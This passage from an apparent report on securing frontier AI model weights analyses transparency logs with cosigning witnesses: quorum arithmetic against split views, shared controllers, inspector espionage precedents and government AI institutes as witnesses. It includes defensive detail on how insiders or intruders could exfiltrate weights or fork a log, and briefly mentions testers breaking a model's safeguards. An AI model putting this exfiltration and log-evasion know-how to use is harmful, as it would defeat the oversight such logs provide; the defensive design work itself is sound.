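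The response to a witness's alarm should depend on the evidence behind it. Two conflicting signed checkpoints could justify blocking all exports of weights until someone finds the cause. A claim of a failed proof, without supporting evidence, should start a check with a deadline of perhaps an hour. If any witness could stop the developer's work with an unsupported alarm, a rival serving as a witness would have the same veto as if its cosignature were required.

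Cankaya's treatment of faults suggests agreeing in advance on a limit for witness outages. A device in Cankaya's system can leak one bit by failing on purpose, so the two sides set a tolerable fault rate and treat anything above it as suspicious. A witness might similarly be allowed an hour of unexplained downtime a month. This would not prevent one well-timed outage, so the gate must also work when any one witness is unavailable.

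### The connection, the software and the staff

A thief might want to become a witness mainly to get into the developer's network. The standard protocol gives a witness little opportunity to do that. The log contacts the witness, so the developer doesn't have to accept incoming connections or give the witness an account. The witness replies with a line or two of text containing a signature or a number. The main technical danger is a malformed reply that exploits a bug in the program that reads it. That program should run on the relay, well away from the weights, and reject anything longer than a signature or in the wrong format.

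Data could also leak outwards if the witness has an accomplice among the developer's staff. A request to the witness may include up to 63 hashes of 32 bytes each, which the accomplice could replace with stolen data. Sending two terabytes of weights this way would take nearly a billion requests, or about 300 years at one every ten seconds. But a typical decryption key is 32 bytes and would fit in place of a single hash, though it would be useful only to someone who already had the encrypted weights. The relay can close this channel by verifying each consistency proof before forwarding it, because made-up hashes will fail the check.

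The developer should write its own client from the public specification or use one that its engineers have reviewed. It should never install a program that the witness supplies, and cosigning gives the witness no reason to ask it to.

People are probably the weakest point. The two organisations' engineers will talk during outages, and over a year or two they may become friendly. A caller from the witness could claim that the log seems to have forked and ask for a temporary login to investigate. Hurel and colleagues describe a comparable case from August 2025, in which attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft, and used them to extract data from customers who had connected it to their Salesforce accounts. Those customers had given a trusted supplier standing access, which a cosigning witness doesn't need. The developer can therefore adopt a rule that nobody from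 the witness ever receives credentials, screen-sharing or a visitor's pass.

A reader of the log needs access, and Hurel and colleagues warn that outsiders often keep access after they stop needing it. They also recount how Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, and all of them soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A reader of an access log does not need model weights, but the case shows how little a developer can do once a confidential file is on someone else's computer.

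### Spies among the inspectors

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched for Iraq's banned weapons between 1991 and 1998, is the best-known example of an inspection body that a government used for espionage. In 1996, US technicians installed equipment to transmit pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* (1999) summarises a Washington Post investigation, which reported that the technicians also hid antennas in this equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The interception had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task, and UNSCOM's leaders denied knowing about it. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not comment on whether it had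 done so without UNSCOM's knowledge. Other press reports, which the Arms Control Association summarised, linked intelligence from UNSCOM's work to the choice of targets for the air strikes of December 1998.

The technicians could do this because they had equipment inside Iraq. A cosigning witness installs nothing on the developer's premises, so this risk applies only to readers who work on site and trustees who supply a device for the gate. UNSCOM's ignorance is a more general warning, because even an honest witness may have contractors or seconded staff who work for someone else. The developer should ask about such staff before appointing a witness.

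The scandal also gave Iraq an excuse to expel inspectors. Iraq expelled the Americans first and then everyone else, according to the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*. A developer tired of scrutiny could likewise use one witness's misconduct as an excuse to remove them all, so the agreement should allow it to suspend only the witness at fault.

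UNSCOM's successor employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments, and its chairman, Hans Blix, promised that they would accept intelligence from national services but give them none. Iraq then let the inspectors into every site they asked to visit, but it was under threat of invasion, so it is hard to say how much the reforms achieved.

Under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rules, a state has 30 days to accept or reject each inspector the agency proposes, and it can object to an inspector at any later time. The agency must then propose someone else. If a state keeps refusing, the director general may refer the matter to the agency's board.

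Iran has shown how a state can abuse this right. In September 2023 it removed about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors for the country. The agency condemned the step but described it as "formally permitted". According to Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023), a diplomat told reporters that Iran had excluded all the French and German inspectors, and that there were already no American or British ones. Iran would not have needed to exclude whole nationalities if it had objected only to suspected spies. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported in November that Iran had not let any inspectors into several of its nuclear sites since the United States and Israel bombed them in June 2025.

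A developer can fairly claim a similar right over the individuals who read its log, because they learn secrets. The claim is much weaker for cosigners, who learn almost nothing if the log is padded and its entries contain random values. In either case, a developer with an unlimited right to reject people could remove the most capable ones, as Iran did. A sensible compromise would require a reason for each objection and keep the existing person in place until a replacement starts, unless there is evidence of spying.

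An intelligence service could secretly control a company that an inspection relies on, and neither party to the inspection might notice. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020 that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer of cipher machines, in 1970. The company sold machines to more than 120 countries, and the two services rigged many of the machines so that they could read customers' messages. Most employees did not know about the arrangement, including Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992 and held for nine months.

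Cosigning is less exposed to this kind of sabotage than secret communication, because the specifications are public, several groups can write software for them, and anyone can check a finished signature. But nobody can tell from a signature whether the machine that made it has leaked its key. A supplier that sold several witnesses machines that leaked their keys to it could sign for all of those witnesses, and would be their common controller even if each witness was honest.

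The developer's purchases also matter, because the random values in the log protect its entries only if they are unpredictable. A rigged random generator would let its maker resume guessing the entries. Inspecting the hardware may not help. Cankaya cites researchers who built a sabotaged chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. A cheap precaution is to hash together the output of two generators from unrelated makers, which keeps the result unpredictable as long as one of them is sound.

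### Which jobs a suspected attacker can hold

A developer can safely let a suspected attacker cosign if it has taken the measures above: random values, padding, a relay that checks traffic in both directions, and a ban on credentials and site visits. The gate must also be able to open without the suspect's cosignature, and the suspect must never be the only witness that the gate and the reader have in common. Under these conditions, a rival can still be unreliable or make unfounded accusations, but it can't steal anything by cosigning. Whether competition law allows the arrangement is a separate question.

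Mirroring is riskier, even if the developer encrypts the entries. The mirror keeps its copies indefinitely, so a key that leaks five years later would decrypt all of them. The mirror could also withhold entries when a reader needs them. A suspect witness should mirror the log only if a second mirror, under different control, stores the same entries and the developer can accept that old entries may eventually become public.

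A developer should not let a witness it suspects of being hostile read its access log. Laurie and colleagues warn that even public certificate logs help attackers, since the names of a company's websites can reveal which software it runs. An access log would give a hostile reader the names of staff, the servers they use and the managers who approve exceptions. If the reader's own side stole the weights, the reader could also hide the theft by marking the log entry as routine. For important accesses, the developer might therefore want two readers who don't report to each other, even if it suspects neither.

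A vote in the gate is the most dangerous role to give a hostile witness. Each trustee holds part of the decryption key, so if one is hostile, an attacker has to corrupt fewer of the others to decrypt the weights in secret. In some designs, a person who approves requests holds no key share, but they still learn of each sensitive transfer before it happens and can delay it. If the developer must involve a body it distrusts, such as one that a state can compel to cooperate, it should offer that body only a cosigning key.

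## How many witnesses are enough, and what makes them independent

If the release gate and the reader each accept any three of five cosignatures, one dishonest witness makes a split view possible. An intruder can show one version of the log to two of the honest witnesses and a conflicting version to the other two, and the dishonest witness signs both. A quorum of four would prevent this, but the gate would stop whenever two witnesses were offline.

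### The quorum arithmetic

Let n be the number of witnesses, k the quorum, and f the number of dishonest witnesses, which will sign anything. Each honest witness signs at most one of two conflicting versions, while each dishonest one may sign both. The two versions can therefore collect at most (n − f) + 2f = n + f cosignatures in total. Each version needs k, so a split view is impossible if 2k > n + f. Otherwise, an intruder who controls which version each honest witness receives can divide them so that both versions reach the quorum, as in the example, where 2k and n + f are both 6.

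The quorum k also has an upper limit. If u of the n witnesses don't sign, whether because they have lost power or because they refuse, the log can keep running only if k is at most n − u.

Combining the two conditions gives n > f + 2u. A dishonest witness can refuse to sign as well as sign twice, so a developer that wants to withstand f dishonest witnesses must set u to at least f. That gives n > 3f, so the smallest panel has 3f + 1 members. Syta and colleagues use the same figure for CoSi. It comes from research on Byzantine failures, in which some computers in a group misbehave in arbitrary ways. They calculated that with more than 3,000 witnesses, as many as 1,000 could collude without being able to rewrite or split the log.

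If all f dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, a panel of 3f + 1 cannot reach a quorum when even one other witness has an outage. Tolerating c outages at the same time requires n > 3f + 2c witnesses. Tolerating one dishonest witness and one outage therefore requires six witnesses and a quorum of four.

| Quorum | Dishonest witnesses it survives without a split view | Absences it survives | Uptime if each witness is up 99% of the time | Time without a quorum per year |
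|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 | 99.97% | 2.6 hours |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 99.94% | 5.2 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 2 | 99.999% | 5 minutes |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 99.90% | 8.6 hours |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 2 | 99.997% | 18 minutes |
| 6 of 7 | 4 | 1 | 99.80% | 18 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 3 | 3 | 99.9998% | 1 minute |

A bare majority of an odd number of witnesses is a poor choice because two majorities may share only one witness, and if that witness is dishonest, nothing prevents a split view. Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, had this weakness when Syta and colleagues described it in 2015. Its users' software accepted any list of relays signed by at least five of nine directory servers, so one server willing to sign two lists could have made a split view possible.

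The gate and the reader can use different quorums. If the gate requires g cosignatures and the reader requires r, the condition becomes g + r > n + f. With seven witnesses, requiring four cosignatures at the gate and six at the reader tolerates two dishonest witnesses, just as 5 of 7 does. The gate would then keep working with three witnesses offline. The reader would lack a quorum for about 18 hours a year and would have to investigate each gap as a possible theft, but these false alarms may be less of a problem than idle servers.

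Benjamin and colleagues give similar advice for website certificates. If browsers accept a certificate with a cosignature from any one of three bodies, whoever monitors the log should collect checkpoints from all three and compare them. Otherwise, a malicious certificate issuer could show each body a different log.

Quorums for a shared decryption key don't need to overlap, because dishonest trustees can misuse the key only if there are enough of them to decrypt. A key that requires three of five trustees is therefore safe from two who collude, although a 3-of-5 quorum of cosignatures fails with one dishonest witness.

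### Uptime, and failures that coincide

The 99% uptime in the table is a realistic minimum. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) sets it as the expected uptime for logs and mirrors in Google's trial of Merkle Tree Certificates, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime in 30 days. For a quorum of 4 of 5, the chance that all five witnesses are up is 0.99⁵, or 95.10%, and the chance that exactly four are up is 5 × 0.99⁴ × 0.01, or 4.80%, so a quorum is available 99.90% of the time. A quorum of 5 of 7 fails only when at least three witnesses are down together. There are 35 ways to choose three witnesses from seven, and any given three are all down one-millionth of the time, so the gate would be without a quorum for slightly under 35 millionths of the year.

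These sums hold only if outages are unrelated, which they rarely are. If three of the seven witnesses rent servers from the same cloud company, and that company has one six-hour outage in a year, the gate stays shut for six hours, 20 times the predicted 18 minutes. If the developer's own relay fails, all seven witnesses become unreachable at once. An attacker who wants to keep the gate shut can also flood several witnesses' servers with traffic at the same time.

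Witnesses that run the same software can also fail together. Hardenize, a company that monitors website security, warned that most certificate logs ran the same code, so a single critical flaw could let an attacker into several of them. Newer logs are only slightly more varied. In *Static CT Logs*, Vasily (2026) asked a mailing list whether any usable log of the new type ran something other than the two dominant programs, Sunlight and TesseraCT. The only candidate was a program by Cloudflare, and an engineer replied that Chrome had rejected its logs for the time being because of intermittent outages that were still unexplained. Using a less common program protects a panel from shared bugs, but fewer people have tested it.

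### Counting controllers instead of witnesses

The number f is hard to estimate because several witnesses can turn dishonest together. For example, a parent company can give orders to all its subsidiaries at once. A better starting point is to list the common controllers, meaning any state, parent company, funder or software supplier that can direct several witnesses at once, and the witnesses each one can direct.

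Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, worked out the theory for servers that store copies of the same data. Instead of assuming that any f servers might fail, they start from a list of groups that could fail together, such as servers under one administration or servers with identical hardware and software. They assume that at any time all the faulty servers belong to one group on the list. For signed data, which a faulty server can withhold but cannot alter unnoticed, they set two conditions:

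- Any two quorums must share at least one server outside any given group.
- For each group, there must be a quorum that contains none of its members.

In an access log, each group consists of the witnesses that one controller can direct. The first condition prevents split views, because the shared witness outside the group is honest and refuses to sign the second version. The second condition keeps the log running if a controller orders all its witnesses to stop signing. If the list consists of every possible set of f witnesses, the conditions reduce to the earlier arithmetic, and the smallest safe quorum is (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up.

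Malkhi and Reiter's main result is that a quorum rule can meet both conditions only if no three groups together include every witness. They leave out the proof, but it is short. Suppose groups X, Y and Z together include every witness. By the second condition, one quorum contains nobody from X and another contains nobody from Y. Any witness in both quorums must then belong to Z, so whoever controls Z can sign both versions.

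If all the witnesses run one of two programs, and each program's supplier can install updates without the witnesses' approval, the two suppliers together control the whole panel. No quorum rule can both prevent either supplier from splitting the log alone and keep the log running when one supplier's witnesses go silent. The developer could require every witness to sign, which would prevent such a split, but either supplier could then halt the developer's work. A 5-of-7 quorum meets both goals only if no supplier controls more than two witnesses, so the panel would need at least four suppliers.

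Few developers could find four separately written witness programs. It is easier to prevent suppliers from controlling the witnesses by having each witness's operator review every update and compile it from source code before installing it. A bug could still take several witnesses offline together or let an attacker into them, so some variety in the programs is still worthwhile.

### A seven-seat panel

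A US developer might appoint seven witnesses, with a quorum of five: a US government institute, a rival US developer, a US audit firm, a US nonprofit, and one body each in Britain, Germany and Japan. If US law allows the government to compel all four US members, one controller can direct four of the seven seats, even though the panel looks well balanced, with four kinds of institution among its US members and three foreign countries.

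The three foreign witnesses can sign one version each, and the four US witnesses can sign both. That makes 3 + 8 = 11 cosignatures, and two conflicting versions need only 10. The British witness could complete the quorum for one version and the German witness for the other, each believing it had seen the only log. The government could also stop the log by ordering its four witnesses not to sign, since the remaining three are too few for a quorum.

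Raising the quorum to 6 of 7 prevents the split view, because two versions would then need 12 cosignatures in total. It does not prevent witnesses from withholding cosignatures, and ordinary outages at any two witnesses at the same time would also stop the gate.

Replacing two US members makes the split view impossible, but replacing only one does not. With three US seats left, the four other witnesses can each sign one version and the US members can each sign both, which gives 4 + 6 = 10 cosignatures, exactly the number the two versions need. If the developer replaces two, for example the audit firm with a Canadian one and the nonprofit with a Brazilian one, the maximum falls to 5 + 4 = 9. The five other witnesses can then also keep the log running without the US members.

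| Panel | Quorum | Seats the US can direct | Cosignatures needed for two versions | Most the US could obtain | Log keeps running if the US seats go silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 7 | 4 | 10 | 11 | No |
| Original | 6 of 7 | 4 | 12 | 11 | No |
| One US seat replaced | 5 of 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Two US seats replaced | 5 of 7 | 2 | 10 | 9 | Yes |

The two-seat limit applies to every controller and counts every witness it can control, directly or indirectly. If the Canadian audit firm keeps its signing key on a server that a US cloud company can open, the US government may again have three seats. If the British and US governments would cooperate in an attack on the log, they have three seats between them. A developer that wants to withstand such a partnership could enlarge the panel to ten and require seven cosignatures, as long as the partners together control no more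 than three seats. Deciding which alliances to count as one controller is a political judgement.

A developer that can't find two more foreign witnesses could keep the original panel and change how it counts their signatures. Syta and colleagues point out that an acceptance rule may use groupings of witnesses instead of a single number, and Malkhi and Reiter give an example in which each group counts as one unit. The four US witnesses would form one unit, and each of the three foreign witnesses would be a separate unit. The gate would require three of the four units, counting the US unit only if at least three of its members had signed.

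Any two quorums then share at least two units, and the US government directs only one. The three foreign witnesses can keep the log running without any US member. The rule requires three US signatures rather than one because two honest US witnesses could otherwise sign different versions.

Under this rule, two dishonest foreign witnesses could split the log, whereas the panel with two replacements would survive any two dishonest members. At 99% uptime for each witness, the gate would also lack a quorum for nearly three hours a year instead of 18 minutes. The rule is still a reasonable temporary arrangement while the developer looks for better witnesses.

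### Panels whose witnesses share a controller

Transparency-log projects have often started with witnesses that depend on one organisation, usually because no others were available. Sigsum's tools come with ready-made policies, which name the logs and witnesses to trust and set the quorum. The first policy for production use, sigsum-generic-2025-1, has witnesses run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis, which all have the same parent company (Rudberg, 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*). Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad also run the policy's two logs, so the parent has influence over both the logs and the witnesses that check them. Rudberg describes the shared ownership as a weakness and expects future policies to add more independent witnesses.

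Sigsum never changes a policy after releasing it. It releases stronger policies under new names, so that old proofs still verify. An access log would also need to keep its old policies unchanged to verify old checkpoints, but the gate should accept only the newest policy for new requests. Otherwise an intruder could choose the weakest policy.

Identifying a policy by name is also risky, because Sigsum's tools will use a policy file saved on the computer in place of a built-in policy with the same name. On a key-management system, an intruder could use this to replace a quorum of five with a quorum of one. A gate should therefore identify its policy by a hash of the contents.

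In early 2025, Simon Josefsson proposed a policy for users of GNU inetutils, a collection of network programs. It would require cosignatures from three of five ArmoredWitness devices, which are small, purpose-built witnesses run by volunteers around the world. Another participant suggested requiring 8 of the 15 devices that existed. Under either policy, two quorums could have only one device in common, so a single dishonest device could let the log show different versions to different users. With 15 witnesses, a quorum of ten would tolerate four dishonest devices and five absent ones.

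A larger quorum would not have made the devices independent, because Google's TrustFabric team operates the whole network. transparency.dev calls the team the one "reputational unit" behind it and asks for more. For someone worried about Google, or about a government that can give Google orders, the 15 devices therefore count as one witness. The 15 custodians do provide some protection, since a fire, a burglary or a local power cut affects only one device. A malicious firmware update would also be hard to hide, because the firmware has its own transparency log and anyone can rebuild it from source to check it.

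Independent operators can also come to depend on a shared list. Witness Network publishes lists of logs for witnesses to accept, and many witnesses load them automatically. Geomys' staging witness updates its lists every 15 minutes (*The Navigli Staging Witness*), IPng's every 17 minutes (*Certificate Transparency*), and Google's several times a day. All three share at least one list. If someone deleted an access log from that list and the witnesses applied the deletion automatically, two of the three could stop cosigning that log within 17 minutes.

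Whoever edits the list can't make a witness sign two versions of a log, because each witness still compares new checkpoints with its own record. The editor is therefore a common controller only in being able to cause signatures from several witnesses to be missing. That still matters for a release gate, but each witness's operator can avoid it by entering the access log's name and key by hand, under its own contract with the developer.

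These are trial services, and their operators openly state their limits. Geomys runs its staging witness in the same process as its trial certificate logs, on a machine that also hosts its production logs, and its monitoring doesn't page an engineer when the witness fails. A developer comparing production witnesses should ask each operator what else runs on the same machine as the witness.

IPng's page lists two public keys for each witness, one for the older signature format and one for the quantum-resistant format, and IPng plans to replace its keys every year. A gate that counted keys could also miscount, by accepting two signatures from one witness as two cosignatures. The policy should link each key to its operator and count each operator once.

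### How browsers choose logs and cosigners

Website certificates provide the largest working example of an independence rule. When a log accepts a certificate, it issues a signed promise to publish it, and browsers check for these promises. Chrome used to require at least one promise from a log run by Google. Hardenize explained that without this rule, a certificate issuer and two log operators could collude to hide a certificate, or a country that was home to all three could force them to. With its own log always involved, Google would have a copy of every certificate.

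Google gave up this privilege for certificates issued from April 15, 2022. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced that the promises must instead come from at least two distinct log operators. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days now needs promises from two logs, and a longer-lived one needs three, with at least two operators in each case.

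The test for whether operators are distinct is fairly light. Under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a new operator asserts by applying that it is "organizationally independent" of all existing operators, and it must report any later change. The rule does not address shared countries, cloud hosts or software. If a log changes hands, Chrome attributes each promise to whoever ran the log when it was made. If a witness is sold, a gate could likewise count its earlier cosignatures under the old owner and later ones under the new owner.

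Firefox has almost the same rule. Wilson (2025), in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*, says Mozilla has no application process of its own and recognises the logs on Google's list, though it may disqualify any of them. So both browsers rely largely on Google's judgement of who is independent. An access log has a similar problem if the developer alone decides which witnesses are distinct.

Two log operators can be enough for certificates because monitors can read every log. Hiding a certificate requires both operators to break their promise to publish it. An access log's witnesses all sign the same log, and most never see its entries, so protection has to come from the overlap between quorums.

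The rules for Merkle Tree Certificates, in which outside bodies cosign each issuer's log, are closer to what a developer would need. In 2025, Google considered requiring cosignatures from two outside mirrors, from one outside mirror with the issuer counting as the second, or from mirrors run by the browser's maker. It also considered requiring Chrome's own cosignature on a log that the issuer hosts publicly. This last option would have produced the smallest certificates, but it would not have used any outside mirrors.

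In April, DeBlasio (2026) described Chrome's preferred version in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*. A standalone certificate would carry the issuer's cosignature and one from a mirror run by a different organisation. The plan was not final, but Clements confirmed the same minimum for the trial in May. To ensure there are enough mirrors, Google expects issuers, at least at first, to run mirrors that all their competitors can use.

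One outside mirror gives weak protection, since an issuer and a single dishonest mirror could together hide a certificate. Chrome has a practical reason to accept this, because certificates are sent at the start of internet connections and each quantum-resistant signature of the type it plans to use adds 2,420 bytes. Benjamin and colleagues therefore let each browser choose the size of its quorum, noting that a larger one reduces the trust placed in any single cosigner. Seven signatures of that size on an access-log checkpoint would total about 17 kilobytes, which is trivial for a gate about to load terabytes of weights, so an AI developer has little reason to copy Chrome's small quorum.

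### The internet's root key

The managers of the internet's root key have gone furthest in choosing people from different countries. The root key is at the top of the chain of signatures that protects the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages the key under a contract with ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names. The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, one on each coast of the United States.

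IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers to activate a device, and five of seven holders of backup shares to recover the key after a disaster. They must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the other company involved in managing the root. IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) also excluded anyone affiliated with the US Department of Commerce, but the current policy doesn't mention the department.

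These thresholds suit the jobs. Nobody is trying to prevent two conflicting ceremonies, so two quorums don't need to share an honest officer. Requiring three of seven officers means PTI can't activate the device with only two corrupt ones, and a ceremony can still go ahead if four can't travel. Recovery should almost never happen, so a higher threshold causes little inconvenience.

IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* calls for the broadest cultural and geographic diversity that the other criteria allow. The current representatives, listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, largely meet this criterion. The seven officers at the eastern site come from seven different countries, and so do the seven at the western site. Of the seven holders of backup shares, two are from the United States and no other country has more than one. No country has close to enough nationals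 in these roles to control either quorum.

But both sites are in the United States, and the officers' smart cards stay there in safe deposit boxes, to which the officers hold the keys. The policy sets the same published PIN, 11223344, for every card. A government that seized a site and forced open three boxes might therefore be able to activate the device without any officer's consent, though it would struggle to hide the break-in. Each witness to an access log should generate its signing key on its own premises and keep it there, since a panel drawn from seven countries offers little protection from a state that can reach all seven keys in one building.

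## Government AI institutes as witnesses

Since 2023, several governments have set up small technical bodies to test frontier models. These institutes are natural candidates for a witness panel because they already work with developers, and their governments have good reason to prevent the theft of weights. But the same governments may want to use the models or decide who else can use them.

### The institutes at the end of 2026

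The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year. In June it still had no statute of its own, and a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

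CAISI depends on developers to give it access. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026, NIST announced that major technology companies would share unreleased models with the government. By early June, the announcement was no longer on the Commerce Department's website, according to Style Magazine's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*.

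The institute has also had trouble keeping a leader. The government hired a director in April and fired that person within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the institute still had no permanent director in November.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government created it in 2023 without an act of Parliament, so it too needs developers' consent. ABC News puts CAISSI's allocation at about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million. Hurel and colleagues report that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

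The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. Unlike CAISI and AISI, it has legal powers over developers, granted by the EU's AI Act, and can use them against a company that refuses to cooperate.

Smaller institutes might fill some of the foreign seats on a panel. Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which already handles information that would help attackers because it receives reports of software vulnerabilities. Germany has established an AI Security Institute, though LawAI, a legal research organisation, describes its beginnings as "virtual". A new institute has no record of keeping secrets, which matters a great deal if it will read the log but little if it will only cosign.

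### Threat intelligence and the power to act

A government AI institute has no model to sell, so it gains nothing by delaying a developer's launch. Its government may also know things that no private witness could find out. For example, an intelligence agency might learn that foreign hackers have begun using a certain block of network addresses. An institute given those addresses could spot a single model copy sent to one of them among thousands of routine backups.

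CAISSI might not receive the list. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for assessing the hacking abilities of AI models. The order assigned this to the National Security Agency (NSA) and other security bodies, and Mondaq notes that the NSA's director has the final say on which models the process covers. NIST has only a consulting role, in a separate part of the order. Three days later, Trump issued a memorandum directing the NSA and several departments to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include sharing information. A developer might therefore get warnings directly from the NSA, without appointing CAISSI to read anything.

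AISI probably has closer ties to intelligence services than the EU AI Office does. When the British government renamed AISI in 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", it promised that the institute would work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. The EU AI Office has no intelligence service of its own and would depend on the intelligence that member states chose to share.

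A state's police can also stop a theft in progress by seizing a server or arresting an insider. Neither CAISI nor AISI has such powers, so either would have to pass the alarm to an agency that does. Since a thief may finish within minutes, the agreement should name that agency and its duty desk in advance.

Reading the log around the clock would strain CAISSI's budget. Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40 of them, less leave. Keeping two on duty for one developer would therefore take ten people and, at an assumed $250,000 each including overheads, cost $2.5 million a year. Covering four developers would use up CAISSI's entire allocation, but only an eighth of AISI's budget.

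Government institutes are constrained by their need for access to models as well as by money. An institute that needs permission to test a developer's next model has a reason not to embarrass that developer with an alarm that might be false. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want better testing, but a developer that lobbies for a witness's funding gains some influence over that witness.

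### How the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer to be sure of complying.

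Anthropic received the order on a Friday afternoon and said that the order did not specify the government's security concerns (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a transparent process based on statute.

Officials had told Anthropic about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2026) first linked this to AISI, whose testers had announced on June 9 that they had partly broken those safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government then lifted the controls and that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by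 July 1. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

The word "approve" is contentious because people disagree about what the government's testing programme has become. The programme is formally voluntary. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the order rules out any mandatory licence. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a licence without a statute, and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt.

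Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* look at what the government has done since. They come from think tanks on opposite sides of US politics, but both conclude that developers now need permission in practice. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a general launch in July. Just Security's legal point still holds for the executive order, but it doesn't help developers much, because the Commerce Department acted under export controls instead.

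The government's motives are also disputed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that officials wanted to hurt Anthropic, which had quarrelled with them over military uses of its models. The Center for American Progress was highly critical but accepted that the action might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Outsiders can't settle this by reading the rules. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) described how the government reportedly finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, and how the nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court for information about it.

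### A witness in the same department

CAISSI and the officials who issue export controls answer to the same secretary. This would hardly matter if CAISSI only cosigned a padded log, because it would learn nothing useful to pass on. But if it could read the entries, it could share a great deal. For example, an entry showing that a French engineer in a London office loaded an unreleased model would be evidence of a violation under an order like the one in June. A developer that expected the secretary to see such an entry might do the work without logging it, and no witness would notice.

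A written barrier between CAISSI and the rest of the department would help only in part, because CAISSI also takes direction from outside the department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, says that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISSI and that the administration planned to move three of its senior staff to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

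Some observers think this could bring CAISSI more prominence and money, while critics fear officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. The critics' concern matters more for a witness, because if CAISSI found that a company in favour with the president had rewritten its log, the finding would be useless unless it was disclosed. CAISSI has already stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. An agreement with CAISSI should therefore require it to send any alarm to a second witness at the same time as it tells its own superiors.

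If the release gate required CAISSI's vote, the department would have a new way to stop a model. Lutnick could tell CAISSI to refuse the developer's requests without issuing a written order like the one Anthropic could dispute in June. The refusals would slow the developer's own research as well as its public service.

The government also has its own interest in the models. Under the June memorandum, security agencies must make the most advanced ones "broadly available to national security professionals", and RUSI reports that Trump and other officials have looked favourably on the government taking stakes in AI companies. No institute should hold a share of the gate's key while other branches of its government seek wider access to the same models. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract hackers.

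### AISI's test of July 2026

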